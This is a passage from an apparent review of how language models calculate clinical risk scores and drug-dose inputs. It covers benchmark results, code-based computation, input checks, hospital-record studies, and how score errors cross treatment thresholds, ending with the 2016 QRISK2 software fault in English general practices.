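The chance that eight random cases all miss a branch is 43% if the branch applies to one case in ten, and 66% if it applies to one in 20. Either none of the eight cases converted from hydrocortisone, or GPT-5.5 ran out of revisions before it fixed the error. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that eight random checks may not cover every branch, and propose testing programs on boundary cases.

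### Training the model to calculate instead

Other researchers have tried to improve the model's own calculation through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers during training. The training environment in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer (within 1% for formulas) and 0 otherwise. Training in it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B from 25.4% to 40.8% on the researchers' own test. The training cases are randomly generated values joined into text, so the model gets little practice at reading real notes.

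Rewarding only the answer can also reward a wrong method that happens to land within the tolerance. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MedCalc-R1*, therefore combine three rewards:

reward = α × format + β × formula + γ × answer

The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each part. A stronger language model checks the formula, which scores +1 if valid and −1 if not. The answer gets a bonus if it is within the tolerance and a penalty if it is outside, plus e^(−|v − v*| ÷ τ), where v is the model's answer, v* is the label and τ controls how quickly the reward falls as v moves away from v*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, on the original MedCalc-Bench.

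| Type of calculator | Untrained | Trained on worked examples | Reinforcement learning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose conversion | 0.0 | 17.5 | 87.5 |
| Physical measurements | 13.4 | 70.5 | 82.2 |
| Laboratory values | 4.3 | 35.0 | 43.3 |
| Risk scores | 17.8 | 29.1 | 36.9 |
| Severity scores | 16.3 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| **All types** | **12.5** | **40.7** | **51.3** |

Dose conversions improved most. Their notes are short and the difficulty lies in the rule, which is what the formula reward teaches. Severity scores, which require many judgements about the note, ended up worse than before any training. (Krohn-Grimberghe credits this method with 74%, but that is the score of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that Wang, Yan and colleagues included for comparison.)

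The closest comparison with code comes from two teams that used the same model, Qwen3-8B. Ye and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning and reached 71.4% on the 887 cases they had relabelled. On MedCalc-Bench-Verified, Zhong and colleagues reached 69.46% by training it on worked examples and 86.73% when it only filled in forms for GPT-5.5's programs. The teams' best results differ by about 15 points, which suggests an advantage for code, but their test cases and training data also differed, and Zhong and colleagues had help from a far stronger model.

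Code is also easier to update than a trained model. When the CDC changed its methadone factor, a programmer could have replaced one line and checked the result. A trained model would need new labels and more training, and might still occasionally use the old factor. But training and code can work together. Zhong and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to reward models for correctly extracting the inputs that matter most.

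### Does exact arithmetic make a wrong score more convincing?

The main argument for separating reading from computing is that a hospital can test the program that computes the score on every branch and cut-off, and the results hold for every patient with the same inputs. Reading cannot be tested this completely, because the next note may be worded in a new way. Separating the two steps also produces a list of inputs, which makes mistakes easier to trace.

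The main objection to using code is that exact computation makes results from misread inputs look reliable. If the model records the 87-year-old man's weight of 106 lb as 106 kg, the program switches to an adjusted weight and returns a clearance of 41.10 mL/min, which looks as precise as the correct 25.24 and comes from the same validated calculator. Similarly, in the HEART case, the code added the points correctly but returned a 4 because the model had not inferred high cholesterol. When a model does the sums in its own text, a clumsy mistake at least gives the reader a reason to distrust the answer, and code removes that warning without preventing the misreadings.

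Using code could increase the number of uncaught errors if clinicians checked its answers less carefully. In Zhong and colleagues' test, the trained Qwen3-8B gave 336 wrong answers without code, compared with 146 for the full system. If clinicians caught half of the 336, 168 would go uncaught, which is more than the full system's total even if nobody checked its answers. For code to increase the number of uncaught errors, clinicians would have to catch at least 57% of the errors made without it, and then become much less watchful when it was used. The tests of OpenMedCalc, AgentMD and Zhong and colleagues' system did not measure whether clinicians trust a wrong score more when it comes from a calculator.

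The objection is therefore mostly a reason to show the inputs. If the software displays "weight: 106 kg" beside the score, a nurse who has seen the patient may notice that the weight is wrong. Displaying only "41.10 mL/min" hides the extracted inputs, which are the most useful by-product of separating extraction from calculation.

### Automatic checks on the inputs

A program can also check the form before it calculates. Each of these checks catches some errors and misses others.

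| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every required field has a value | Albumin left blank | Haemoglobin entered as albumin |
| Every measurement has an accepted unit | Creatinine of 124 with no unit | 106 lb recorded as 106 kg |
| The value is within a plausible range | Albumin of 17.1 g/dL | Weight of 106 kg instead of 48 kg |
| The note contains the quoted evidence | A value that appears nowhere in the note | A genuine value from the wrong admission |
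| Repeated runs agree | An occasional slip | A misreading that every run shares |

*MedCalc-Pro* measures the effect of such checks most directly. Its system checks that every input is present and has the right type, category and unit. A language model then compares the inputs with the note, and any failure sends the system back to the extraction step. The researchers removed all these checks at once and ran the system with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Accuracy fell from 59.5% to 53.4% on cases that needed several calculators. On cases where one calculator feeds another, as the Charlson index feeds LACE, it fell from 75.8% to 64.5%, a difference of only seven patients because there were 62 such cases. The experiment does not separate the effect of the simple checks from that of the comparison with the note, which may account for most of the benefit.

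MedCalc-Pro does not check whether values fall within plausible ranges, and no paper on the other systems described here measured the effect of adding such checks. Range checks take almost no computation, and one on albumin would have stopped the haemoglobin value that GPT-4 entered as albumin in MedCalc-Bench. The limits have to be wide, because very ill patients have extreme results. An upper glucose limit of 500 mg/dL would have rejected the true value of 527 in the sodium example. A sensible program would ask someone to confirm an extreme value rather than refuse to calculate.

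For quoted evidence, the model copies the words that support each entry and the program searches for them in the note. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) measured how often such quotations fail to match the source, though in scientific papers rather than patient notes. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's quotations, 7.7% scored below the pass mark of 80 out of 100 for similarity to the source text, but only 1.4% did when evidence from tables and figures was excluded. If models invent quotations as rarely in patient notes, searching for the words will catch few errors. GPT-5's mistake about the "old myocardial infarction" would have passed, because the words it relied on were in the note.

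*VERGE* (2026), a system that looks for symptoms of bowel cancer in the notes of younger adults, adds a second check. It compares each finding with the full note to determine whether the quoted words concern the patient, refer to the right time and support the finding. A positive finding must pass both this check and the search for the quotation. A negative finding passes unless the system finds evidence that the symptom is present. Findings that fail go back for revision.

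Negative findings are harder to check, because a note usually has nothing to quote about a symptom nobody mentioned. The prompt in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* allows "no" only for findings explicitly denied in the note. A program could then require a quotation for every "no" as well as every "yes", and treat everything else as unknown.

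Running the extraction several times catches random errors, but it leaves some cases without an answer. Ye and colleagues gave 15% of cases no new label because too few of their five runs agreed. If each run were wrong 10% of the time and the errors were independent, at least four of the five would be wrong in only about one case in 2,000. But the physicians disagreed with 13 of the 50 new labels they reviewed. Those were contested cases, and some of the physicians' answers may have been wrong, but 13 in 50 is far more than independent errors would produce. Five runs of one model have the same training and prompt, so they can all make the same mistake.

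## From test cases to hospital records: longer documents and unnamed calculators

Vignettes usually supply every input, and the question names the calculator. In a hospital, a doctor may have two discharge letters, a heart scan and several laboratory reports for one patient, with repeated values that disagree, and may want to know only whether an operation is too risky. Some pages may be scans, and staff use abbreviations that people elsewhere would not recognise. *MedCalc-Pro* acknowledges that its 2,268 cases, which come from earlier benchmarks and published case reports, contain little of this noise.

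Several teams have now tested models on real records. Most chose the calculator in advance, so their results show only how well models read untidy documents. Other benchmarks test whether a model can choose the right calculator.

### Heart scores from hospital letters in Berlin

In *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues at the Charité's heart centre in Berlin compared models with the hospital's own doctors. For 179 patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), the models read a discharge letter and calculated HAS-BLED and CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which estimates the risk of stroke. For 76 patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve, they calculated EuroSCORE II, which estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery, from one long document containing two discharge letters and three examination reports.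 The documents were in German and the prompts in English. The team removed the treating physicians' recorded scores from the documents and kept them for comparison.

Two cardiologists worked out the reference scores independently, without seeing the physicians' scores, and a third settled disagreements. They followed fixed rules, such as using the most recent value when one appeared more than once and recording "moderately impaired" pumping of the heart as 35%. They also assumed that missing laboratory values were normal, so the reference scores have the same weakness as systems that treat all missing information as reassuring.

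The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in three set-ups. In the first, the model read the whole document and returned the score by itself. In the second, it answered a separate question about each input, with passages retrieved from the medical literature, and code calculated the score. The third was the same as the second, except that instructions written by experts replaced the retrieved passages. For example, one instruction was to infer diabetes from the latest HbA1c even if nobody had written down the diagnosis.

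The table gives averages over the three scores. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa and here measures whether patients fall in the right risk group. The error is the square root of the average squared difference from the reference.

| Source of the score | Agreement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Treating physicians | 0.31 | 1.34 |
| Model alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Model with retrieved literature, plus code | 0.39 | 1.85 |
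| Model with expert instructions, plus code | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The last two set-ups calculated the score in the same way, so the difference between them must come from how well the models read the documents. Expert instructions doubled the agreement, which suggests that a model needs both the published rule and an explanation of how doctors at the hospital express each criterion.

Models working alone made two main kinds of error. They often used the everyday meaning of a term instead of the score's definition. CHA₂DS₂-VASc gives a point for any history of hypertension, but HAS-BLED gives one only if systolic pressure is above 160, and the models often gave the HAS-BLED point to patients with controlled blood pressure. They also miscalculated EuroSCORE II's long equation, as models did with SCORE2 in the vignettes of Ferreira Santos and colleagues. Roeschl and colleagues recalculated EuroSCORE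 II from the inputs each model had listed. For five of the six models, the recalculated score matched the reported one in at most 15.8% of patients. For CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which only requires adding points, every model's total matched its own inputs in more than 97% of cases.

With expert instructions, the models read 99.3% of the inputs correctly for HAS-BLED, 97.4% for CHA₂DS₂-VASc and 95.0% for EuroSCORE II. EuroSCORE II has 18 inputs, so if errors were independent, the models would read all of them correctly for only about 40% of patients. Many of these inputs have little effect on the score, which helps explain why the scores were still fairly accurate. The hardest inputs included the grade of heart failure symptoms, on which the cardiologists also disagreed most.

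The comparison is weaker evidence against the physicians than it first appears. They had recorded HAS-BLED for only 20.1% of the patients with atrial fibrillation, about 36 people, and their agreement on it was slightly worse than chance (−0.06). If their overall agreement of 0.31 is a simple average across the three scores, their agreement on the other two averaged about 0.50. The physicians were also working under time pressure and may have copied old scores. Their scores tended to be too low, and Roeschl and colleagues argue that facts missing from the letters cannot explain this, because undocumented risk factors would have raised the physicians' scores. But a doctor may know that a diagnosis in the letter is wrong and rightly leave out its points, which would lower the score.

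Some of these differences could affect treatment. Among 142 patients with a physician's CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, the pipeline running DeepSeek-R1 correctly found 11 who had an indication for blood thinners that their physicians had missed, and two who might not have needed them. Both the pipeline and the physicians missed two others who should have been recommended treatment.

These results come from one hospital, and the researchers warn that their instructions may partly reflect that hospital's writing style. Of the 90 eligible patients with valve disease, they included only the 76 with comprehensive digital records.

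### When a scan ticks both boxes

The Berlin team checked the scanned text by hand and corrected errors before the models read it. In *AI-Automated Risk Operative Stratification for Severe Aortic Stenosis* (Garin, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), such errors reached the models. The study tested 12 open models on 38 items, using the files of 231 patients in Fribourg, Switzerland. Overall accuracy was 94.7%, but the scanning software sometimes turned a checkbox into "x Yes x No", and all 12 models then recorded the condition as present, although they had been instructed to report missing data. The models recorded hypertension in 90.0% of patients, compared with 73.6% on a manual check, and abnormal blood fats in 80.1%, compared with 47.6%.

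EuroSCORE II, the score this team was calculating, uses neither condition, but hypertension would add a point to CHA₂DS₂-VASc. Comparing several models would not have caught the error, because they all made it. Garin and colleagues propose that software mark contradictory entries as missing before a score is calculated.

### Clot risk in 20 Chinese hospitals

Small errors matter more when a calculator has many inputs. In *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two scores that hospitals use to decide which patients need protection against blood clots. Padua has 11 items, and the team split Caprini into 38. Nineteen specialists reviewed the instructions over three rounds, and the researchers refined them on 50 patients from ten hospitals. They then tested Qwen3-Next, an open model, on 200 patients from 20 other hospitals,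 and used code to add up the points.

| Score | Items read correctly | Patients in the right risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Padua | 99% | 96% |
| Caprini | 98% | 86% |

For Caprini, the published counts total 128 errors in 7,600 readings, or about two errors for every three patients. About three-fifths of the errors involved bed rest or surgery. The model missed "currently at bed rest" in 20 patients and wrongly recorded "confined to bed for more than 72 hours" in 20 patients. These may be mostly the same patients, who would then get two points instead of one. In one case, the model inferred long bed rest from notes about raising and dressing a limb after an operation.

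The model's Caprini errors mostly put patients in too high a risk group. The published rates imply that only nine of the 200 patients were low-risk, and the model identified two of them. Its Padua errors mostly put patients in too low a group, and it missed about one in nine high-risk patients. This was probably in part because it overlooked reduced mobility, which is worth three of the four points needed for high risk, in 13 of the 88 patients who had it. The article describes eight low-risk patients labelled high-risk, but its sensitivity figures fit only the reverse, with high-risk patients labelled low-risk.

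### Are the scores worst for the sickest patients?

In *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, Borcard, Calek and colleagues tested 17 models on German diagnosis lists from 200 patients at an orthopaedic hospital in Zurich. They included 50 patients from each of the first four classes of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) scale, which range from healthy (class I) to having a disease that constantly threatens life (class IV). Two orthopaedic surgeons and a chiropractor scored every list and then agreed on a reference score. The models matched the reference score exactly in 34% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the prompt included a scoring guide. Pairs of human raters matched each other in 84% to 89% of cases.

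The table shows exact matches for the best open model and the best setting of GPT-5. The last column is the intraclass correlation among the three raters, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| ASA class | GPT-OSS-120B with guide | GPT-5 without guide | Agreement among raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 98% | 98% | 1.00 |
| II | 92% | 92% | 0.99 |
| III | 68% | 62% | 0.94 |
| IV | 56% | 46% | 0.88 |

GPT-OSS-120B scored only 36% in class IV without the guide, and GPT-5 fell to 34% with it. Part of the decline comes from the task itself. Healthy patients' scores were easy to get right because these patients have few or no diseases to count and the prompt supplied the points for age. Each additional diagnosis gives the model another chance to make an error and miss the exact score.

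The lists were also less complete for sicker patients. "Renal insufficiency" without a stage may or may not earn points, and the points for diabetes depend on its complications. Borcard and colleagues counted more mismatches from misapplied scoring rules than from gaps in the records, yet they conclude that record quality limits the models more than reasoning does.

Exact matching also understates the models' accuracy. The raters reviewed the 43 mismatches that GPT-OSS-120B made with the guide and judged the model right in 11 and the reference right in 22, with no single correct answer in the other ten. By that count, the model was clearly wrong for 11% of patients rather than 21.5%. However, the raters had set the reference themselves and knew which answer came from the model.

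Di Maio, Stopper and colleagues (2026), in a Milan study titled *Evaluation of Small and Large Language Models*, found much closer agreement on the same index, but in healthier patients. GPT-5.2 reached a weighted kappa of 0.97 on 101 orthopaedic patients, none of them in ASA class IV. Only 59.4% of its scores matched the reference exactly, partly because the reference was the average of two clinicians' scores. The clinicians differed by one point in about 23 patients, so the average ended in a half and no whole-number score could match it.

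Models can do well with very ill patients if someone prepares the information. In *Evaluation of the reliability of large language models for ASA-PS classification*, Iwabu, Juri and colleagues (2026) gave summaries of 32 heart surgery patients to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 and asked for the ASA class, which is a clinical judgement rather than a calculation. The models matched a panel of specialists in 59% to 75% of cases, compared with 42% for two trainees. The summaries left out many normal test results, so the models did not have to search a long record for what mattered.

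Whether models do worst on the sickest patients also depends on whether researchers measure the exact score or the risk group. In the Chinese study, the model correctly identified 96% of patients in the highest Caprini group, a larger share than in any other group. The highest group starts at five points and has no upper limit, so a patient with a true score of 9 stays in it even if the model misses three points. The evidence suggests that a model's exact score is least reliable for the sickest patients, but it may still put them in the right risk group if their true scores are far above the cut-off.

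### Choosing the calculator

In the tests so far, someone had already decided which score to calculate. Wan, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested that decision in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, using 1,009 multiple-choice questions about 35 calculators. They cut off published case reports just before the doctors used a calculator and asked which calculator would be suitable. On 100 of the questions, OpenAI's o1 scored 66.0%, while two medical trainees scored 90% and 69%.

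The best models usually knew what a calculator was for but misunderstood the patient's situation. GPT-4o, for example, assumed that a patient who already had an organ failure score did not need another, although doctors repeat that score to track the illness. The questions were easier than real choices in one respect, because Wan and colleagues never offered two similar calculators together. Some questions were also unfair, because the doctors in the case report may have passed over another suitable calculator.

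*MedCalc-Pro* removes the answer options. A typical question asks which tools would assess a patient's risks of stroke and bleeding. The system must choose CHA₂DS₂-VASc and HAS-BLED from 77 calculators and compute both. The table gives the percentage of correct scores for the MedCalc-Pro researchers' own system and for the formula-retrieval system of Wang, Xia and colleagues. Both systems use the model gpt-oss-120b.

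| Type of case | MedCalc-Pro's system | Formula-retrieval system |
|---|---|---|
| One calculator, named in the question | 80.2 | 75.4 |
| Several calculators, not named | 59.5 | 13.7 |
| One calculator feeding another, not named | 75.8 | 0.0 |

The retrieval system failed because it could not find the right formula from a description of the clinical goal. Good results on questions that name the calculator are therefore weak evidence of how a system will handle a doctor's usual request.

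In cases with several calculators, 883 of 1,120 errors (79%) came from failing to find a suitable calculator, failing to select it or selecting too many. The researchers nevertheless suggest that the main difficulty in these cases shifts from choosing calculators to extracting their inputs. Some of the 883 errors may have been reasonable choices, because the team created the list of correct calculators for most cases by combining earlier questions about the same patient. A useful calculator that nobody had asked about would therefore count as wrong.

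*MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also makes the model look for the patient's data. Each of its 118 tasks describes a clinical situation, such as chest pain in an emergency department, that calls for several scores. The model has to write database queries to find the inputs, and it can search the web and run code. The database contains real intensive-care and hospital records, with invented patients added for the tasks. The table gives average percentages for the best of the 23 models and for CalcMate-30B, a smaller model that the team trained to plan its work and use the tools at every step.

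| Model | Required calculators chosen | Required data found | Results correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.7 | 71.1 | 33.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6 | 53.9 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 59.8 | 53.1 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1 | 55.5 | 26.5 |
| CalcMate-30B | 65.7 | 75.3 | 20.1 |

Some models guessed how the database was organised and kept repeating queries that had failed. Most relied on memory for the scoring rules and did the arithmetic without code. GPT-5, for example, ran code about once every 17 tasks. CalcMate ran code about eight times per task and found more of the data than Claude Opus 4.5, but got fewer results right.

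These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The task is also stricter than ordinary practice, since GPT-5 drafted the list of scores that each situation "required". People reviewed the lists, but a good doctor might still skip one of the scores. Many hospitals can avoid leaving the choice of score to a model. For example, a clinic that treats atrial fibrillation can have its software calculate CHA₂DS₂-VASc for every patient, as the Berlin team did.

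Even then, the software has to recognise when a calculator doesn't suit a patient. In Jin and colleagues' test on emergency notes from Yale, reviewers judged that 10.6% of the patients they checked were ineligible for the score calculated for them.

### From finished records to live use

Models read hospital letters almost as well as vignettes when the calculator is fixed, its inputs are few and experts have explained how to recognise them. In both settings, models are weak at long equations and code corrects this. Results from vignettes are a poor guide to how models perform on scores with dozens of inputs, badly scanned pages or requests that do not name a calculator.

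The hospital studies of calculators described here all used records from past care. A discharge letter sums up a stay after the doctors have made their diagnoses, but a score on the day of admission has to be calculated from incomplete notes. Several teams also selected patients or hospitals with complete records. Both choices probably make the results better than they would be in daily use.

The closest evidence from live use concerns a different task. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads cancer patients' notes and grades six side effects of immunotherapy on a standard scale. On 263 older notes, it detected current side effects with an F1 of 0.92. When they ran it for three months on 884 new notes as they came in, the comparable F1, which also covered judgements about the cause,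 fell to 0.72, and the system's grades fully matched human review in 62% of notes. They attribute the decline to changes in the mix of patients and in how clinicians wrote their notes. A calculator that reads notes would face the same changes, so a hospital needs to test it on its own incoming records before relying on results from old ones.

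## From a wrong score to a wrong decision

Most wrong scores hurt nobody. An input error first has to change the score, and the wrong score then has to fall on the other side of an action threshold from the right one. The clinician has to act on it, and the patient has to end up worse off than the right score would have left them. The probability of harm is a product in which each factor applies only to the cases that got past the step before (the bar means "given"):

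P(harm) = P(wrong score) × P(crosses a threshold | wrong score) × P(clinician acts on it | crosses) × P(patient comes to harm | clinician acts)

This example uses invented numbers to show the possible scale of harm. Suppose software computes 10,000 scores and 7% are wrong, close to the share of cases that Zhong and colleagues' system got wrong after misreading an input. If one in five of those 700 errors moves the score across a threshold, 140 patients get a different recommendation. If clinicians follow it for 100 of them, and one in 50 of those patients is harmed as a result, the errors harm two patients.

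The tests of language models described so far measure the first factor and sometimes the second. Because the hospital studies used past records, they can't show how often a wrong score leads to harm.

The second factor depends on how many patients are close to a threshold. *Elevated Major Adverse Cardiac Event (MACE) Risk With a HEART Score* (Janese, Byun-Andersen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average HEART score of 3.60 among patients with chest pain at a Louisiana emergency department who had no major cardiac event in the next 90 days. The usual cut-off for sending people home lies between 3 and 4, so many of these patients were probably one point from crossing it.

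### A missed risk factor and a HEART score of 3

For example, a 70-year-old with chest pain might have a slightly suspicious history, a normal electrocardiogram and a normal troponin. Age adds two points. Three risk factors (high blood pressure, diabetes and high cholesterol) add two more, for a total of 4. If the model fails to infer the high cholesterol from a prescription, it counts two risk factors, adds one point for them and returns a 3.

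*HEART Score of Four for Age and Risk Factors* (Webb, Streitz and colleagues, 2020) describes six patients from a military emergency department whose HEART score of 4 came entirely from age and risk factors. According to the paper, doctors typically admit patients who score above 3.

The American *2021 Guideline for the Evaluation and Diagnosis of Chest Pain* (Gulati, Levy and colleagues, 2021) defines low risk as a less than 1% chance of death or a major cardiac event within 30 days, and considers it reasonable to send low-risk patients home without urgent heart tests. Its tables give a low-risk HEART score as "<3" and an intermediate one as 4–6, which leaves 3 in neither group. The "<3" is probably a misprint for "≤3", since other sources count 0 to 3 as low risk.

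The guideline also requires normal troponin results on the first and repeat tests. The 47-year-old man from the earlier sections had a troponin more than three times the limit, so this rule would have protected him even if the model had missed all his risk factors and returned a 3, but it does not protect the 70-year-old, whose troponin is normal.

*Exponential Modeling and Confidence Interval Analysis Reveal Limited Precision* (Dobies, 2026) collected event rates from the early HEART studies. Within 30 days, 2.6% of patients with a score of 3 had a major cardiac event (95% confidence interval 0.4–4.8%), compared with 4.5% of those with a score of 4 (1.8–7.2%). If misreadings sent home 1,000 patients with a true score of 4, about 45 would have an event in that time. The misreadings would not have caused all 45, because some would have happened in hospital too, and the early studies also counted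 procedures to reopen blocked arteries, which are treatments.

The two intervals overlap so much that the data barely distinguish a score of 3 from a score of 4, and some researchers think the cut-off is in the wrong place. In Louisiana, 21 of the 478 patients who scored 3 or less (4.4%) had an event, and all 21 scored exactly 3. Janese and colleagues also give 4.4% as the rate for a score of 3 alone, but that rate must have been higher, because the 478 include patients with lower scores. They suggest sending home only patients who score 2 or less. Under that rule, the misread 70-year-old would stay for observation, and the dangerous mistake would be one that lowers a score from 3 to 2.

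The misreading would not affect decisions in some hospitals, because they don't use the HEART score. Dobies points out that the European guideline relies on repeated high-sensitivity troponin tests and does not include HEART among its recommended tools.

### An overestimated creatinine clearance and the dose of a blood thinner

Direct-acting oral anticoagulants (DOACs) are blood thinners that build up in the body when the kidneys work poorly, so doctors choose the dose by creatinine clearance. The 87-year-old man from the first section has a true clearance of 25.2 mL/min. Misreading his weight in pounds as kilograms gave 41.1 or 55.7 mL/min, depending on whether the program adjusted the weight. Suppose he has atrial fibrillation and needs a DOAC to prevent a stroke. The table shows how the advice in MHRA's *Direct-acting oral anticoagulants (DOACs)*, a 2023 notice from the UK's medicines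 regulator, applies to each figure.

| Drug | 25.2 mL/min (correct) | 41.1 mL/min | 55.7 mL/min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dabigatran | Do not use | Consider adjusting the dose | No adjustment |
| Edoxaban | Reduce the dose | Reduce the dose | No adjustment |
| Rivaroxaban | Use with caution and adjust the dose | Adjust the dose | No adjustment |
| Apixaban | Reduce the dose | Reduce for some patients | Reduce for some patients |

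A 63% error that raises the score from 25.2 to 41.1 doesn't change the recommendation for edoxaban, but it makes dabigatran appear permitted when it is forbidden.

A doctor can also get a figure that is too high by using the wrong formula, even if the arithmetic is correct. Laboratories routinely report kidney function as an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), calculated with equations such as CKD-EPI. The 2021 CKD-EPI equation gives 48.6 for this man. The MHRA's 2019 notice *Prescribing medicines in renal impairment* warns that eGFR can overestimate kidney function in some patients and that using it to dose DOACs is known to increase the risk of bleeding.

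The notice describes one case in which using the wrong estimate of kidney function seems to have led to a wrong dose and then to harm. A doctor used eGFR to choose an elderly patient's starting dose of a DOAC. The patient then had a significant bleed, and a later review using creatinine clearance found that the dose had been too high. The bleed remains a suspected reaction, since some patients bleed on the correct dose too.

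The last factor in the formula, how often a dose that is wrong for a patient's kidney function causes harm, is poorly understood even when no language model is involved. *Widespread inappropriate prescribing for older people with reduced kidney function* (Thomas, Glidewell and colleagues, 2025) found only five studies of harm from general practice and similar settings. Four of them measured deaths. Two found no significant difference, one found 6–8% higher mortality, and one found mortality ranging from unchanged to 30% lower.

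### An underestimated risk and a treatment not offered

For patients with atrial fibrillation, doctors use the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score to help decide whether to give a blood thinner. NICE, which issues treatment guidance for England, considers one necessary at a score of 2 or more. A 60-year-old woman with high blood pressure scores 2, with one point for her sex and one for the blood pressure. If the model misses the blood pressure, she scores 1, which removes the case for treating her. A 68-year-old man with high blood pressure also scores 2, with one point for age and one for the blood pressure, and the same mistake lowers his score to 1. He may still be treated, because NICE regards men with a score of 1 as being at intermediate risk and asks doctors to consider treatment for them.

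The threshold for statin treatment is on a continuous scale. NICE's *Quality statement 3* (2015), updated in 2025, sets it at a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years and leaves the final choice to the patient after a discussion. An underestimate of two percentage points, about as large as the models' typical errors in the SCORE2 study, would move a patient in England from 11% to 9%, below the threshold.

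That patient may never have the discussion. NICE tells general practices to estimate risk from data already in their records and to prioritise people at 10% or more for a full assessment. If software estimates someone's risk as 9% at this stage, the practice may not invite them, and no clinician will have looked at the score.

The cost of such an error depends on how far the patient's true risk is from the threshold. Suppose that a treatment removes a fraction f of the risk r, and that its side effects and inconvenience are as bad as an added risk of c. Its net benefit is then f × r − c. If the guideline puts the threshold t at the point where the benefit just equals the drawbacks, c equals f × t, and

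net benefit = f × (r − t)

If f is 25% and t is 10%, again only as an illustration, a patient with a true risk of 11% who misses treatment loses a net benefit of 0.25 percentage points. A patient with a true risk of 20% who misses it loses 2.5 points, ten times as much. A wrong decision therefore does fairly little harm when the true risk is close to the threshold, and the worst errors are the large ones, such as leaving out a major risk factor.

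Real thresholds are not exactly at that balance point, because guideline committees also consider cost and change their minds about the evidence. Until 2014, NICE set the statin threshold at 20%. An error that turns 11% into 9% affects the recommendation now but would not have done so then.

### Too high or too low

Underestimating a patient's risk usually leads to too little care, whereas overestimating kidney function leads to too much of a drug. A developer who tuned a model to err on the high side would therefore make its HEART scores safer but its drug doses more dangerous.

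Overestimating risk can also cause harm. A CHA₂DS₂-VASc score that is too high can lead a doctor to prescribe an unnecessary blood thinner, which raises the patient's risk of bleeding. A HEART score that is too high keeps people in hospital unnecessarily. In the trial results that Gulati and colleagues summarise, a care pathway based on HEART raised the share of patients sent home from the emergency department from 18% to 40% and cut the average stay from 21.9 to 9.9 hours. Scores that were a point too high would reduce these gains.

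Clinicians are more likely to notice harm from giving a treatment than harm from not giving it. A bleed soon after a patient starts a new drug prompts someone to check the dose, but a heart attack three years after a patient wasn't offered a statin looks like bad luck, and few people would recheck the score.

### One slip or the same mistake every time

A fault in the software gives the same patient the same wrong score every year, whereas a nurse who types a weight wrongly affects one patient, and the next person to calculate the score will probably get it right. If 7% of scores are wrong at random, the chance that a patient gets a wrong score two years running is 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5%.

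Random errors also partly cancel in an average, because some are too high and others too low, but this doesn't help the individual patient. Systematic errors don't cancel, and they can fall on one group, as the error from the misspelt liver disease key did. A fault that affects one patient in 100 produces 100 wrong scores in 10,000, far fewer than the 700 in the illustration above, but it may make those patients' scores wrong every time. However, a single well-chosen test case can expose the fault, and one correction then fixes it for everybody.

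Language models make both random and systematic errors. Some of their readings vary from run to run, but they can also make the same mistake consistently. In the Fribourg study, for example, all 12 models misread double-ticked boxes.

### Faulty calculators in English hospitals and general practices

In the best-known precedent, ordinary software also misread patient records. The software calculated QRISK2, which estimates the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke and preceded the QRISK3 tool that NICE now recommends. The company TPP had built the calculator into SystmOne, a records system that many English general practices use. The calculator could fill in its inputs automatically from the diagnosis codes in a patient's record.

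In 2016 TPP found that this step was faulty. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) gives the company's explanation. Some clinical codes were missing from the tool before its integration into SystmOne, and further errors arose in translating the coding system that QRISK2 used into the one that SystmOne used. The formula itself was sound. According to the letter that NHS England sent to practices, published by Geddes (2016), in *In full*, the fault did not affect doctors who cleared the form and typed in the data themselves, or anyone who used QRISK2 online. (That alternative has since narrowed. NICE's *Update information* records that in October 2025 it removed its reference to the online QRISK3, because healthcare professionals should not use it for direct patient care.)

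Scores dating back to 2009 may have been wrong. TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. MHRA (2016) stated that some scores were too high and others too low, and that the overall risk to patients was low. TPP disabled the calculator while investigating, then repaired it.

NHS England told practices that the average change in score was fairly small and that the main danger was a change that crossed a treatment threshold. It asked them to review patients in this order:

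1. Patients not on statins whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more, along with some whose other conditions call for statins anyway
2. Patients not on statins whose score had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20%
3. Patients on statins whose score had fallen from 10% or more to below 10%
4. Patients with untreated high blood pressure whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more

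TPP expected only a "handful" of patients to need another appointment because the error had pushed them across a threshold. Nobody published a count to confirm this, and the review could not easily produce one, because practices compared the old score with a new one based on current data. A patient might have crossed 10% because of the fault or because they were seven years older.

The third group shows how hard such an error is to undo. Statins lower cholesterol, which is one of the calculator's inputs, so nobody could tell what these patients' scores would have been without treatment. Geddes' letter suggested explaining this to the patients and letting them choose whether to continue the drug or try stopping it. A national body also had to trace patients who had moved elsewhere so that practices could be told about them.

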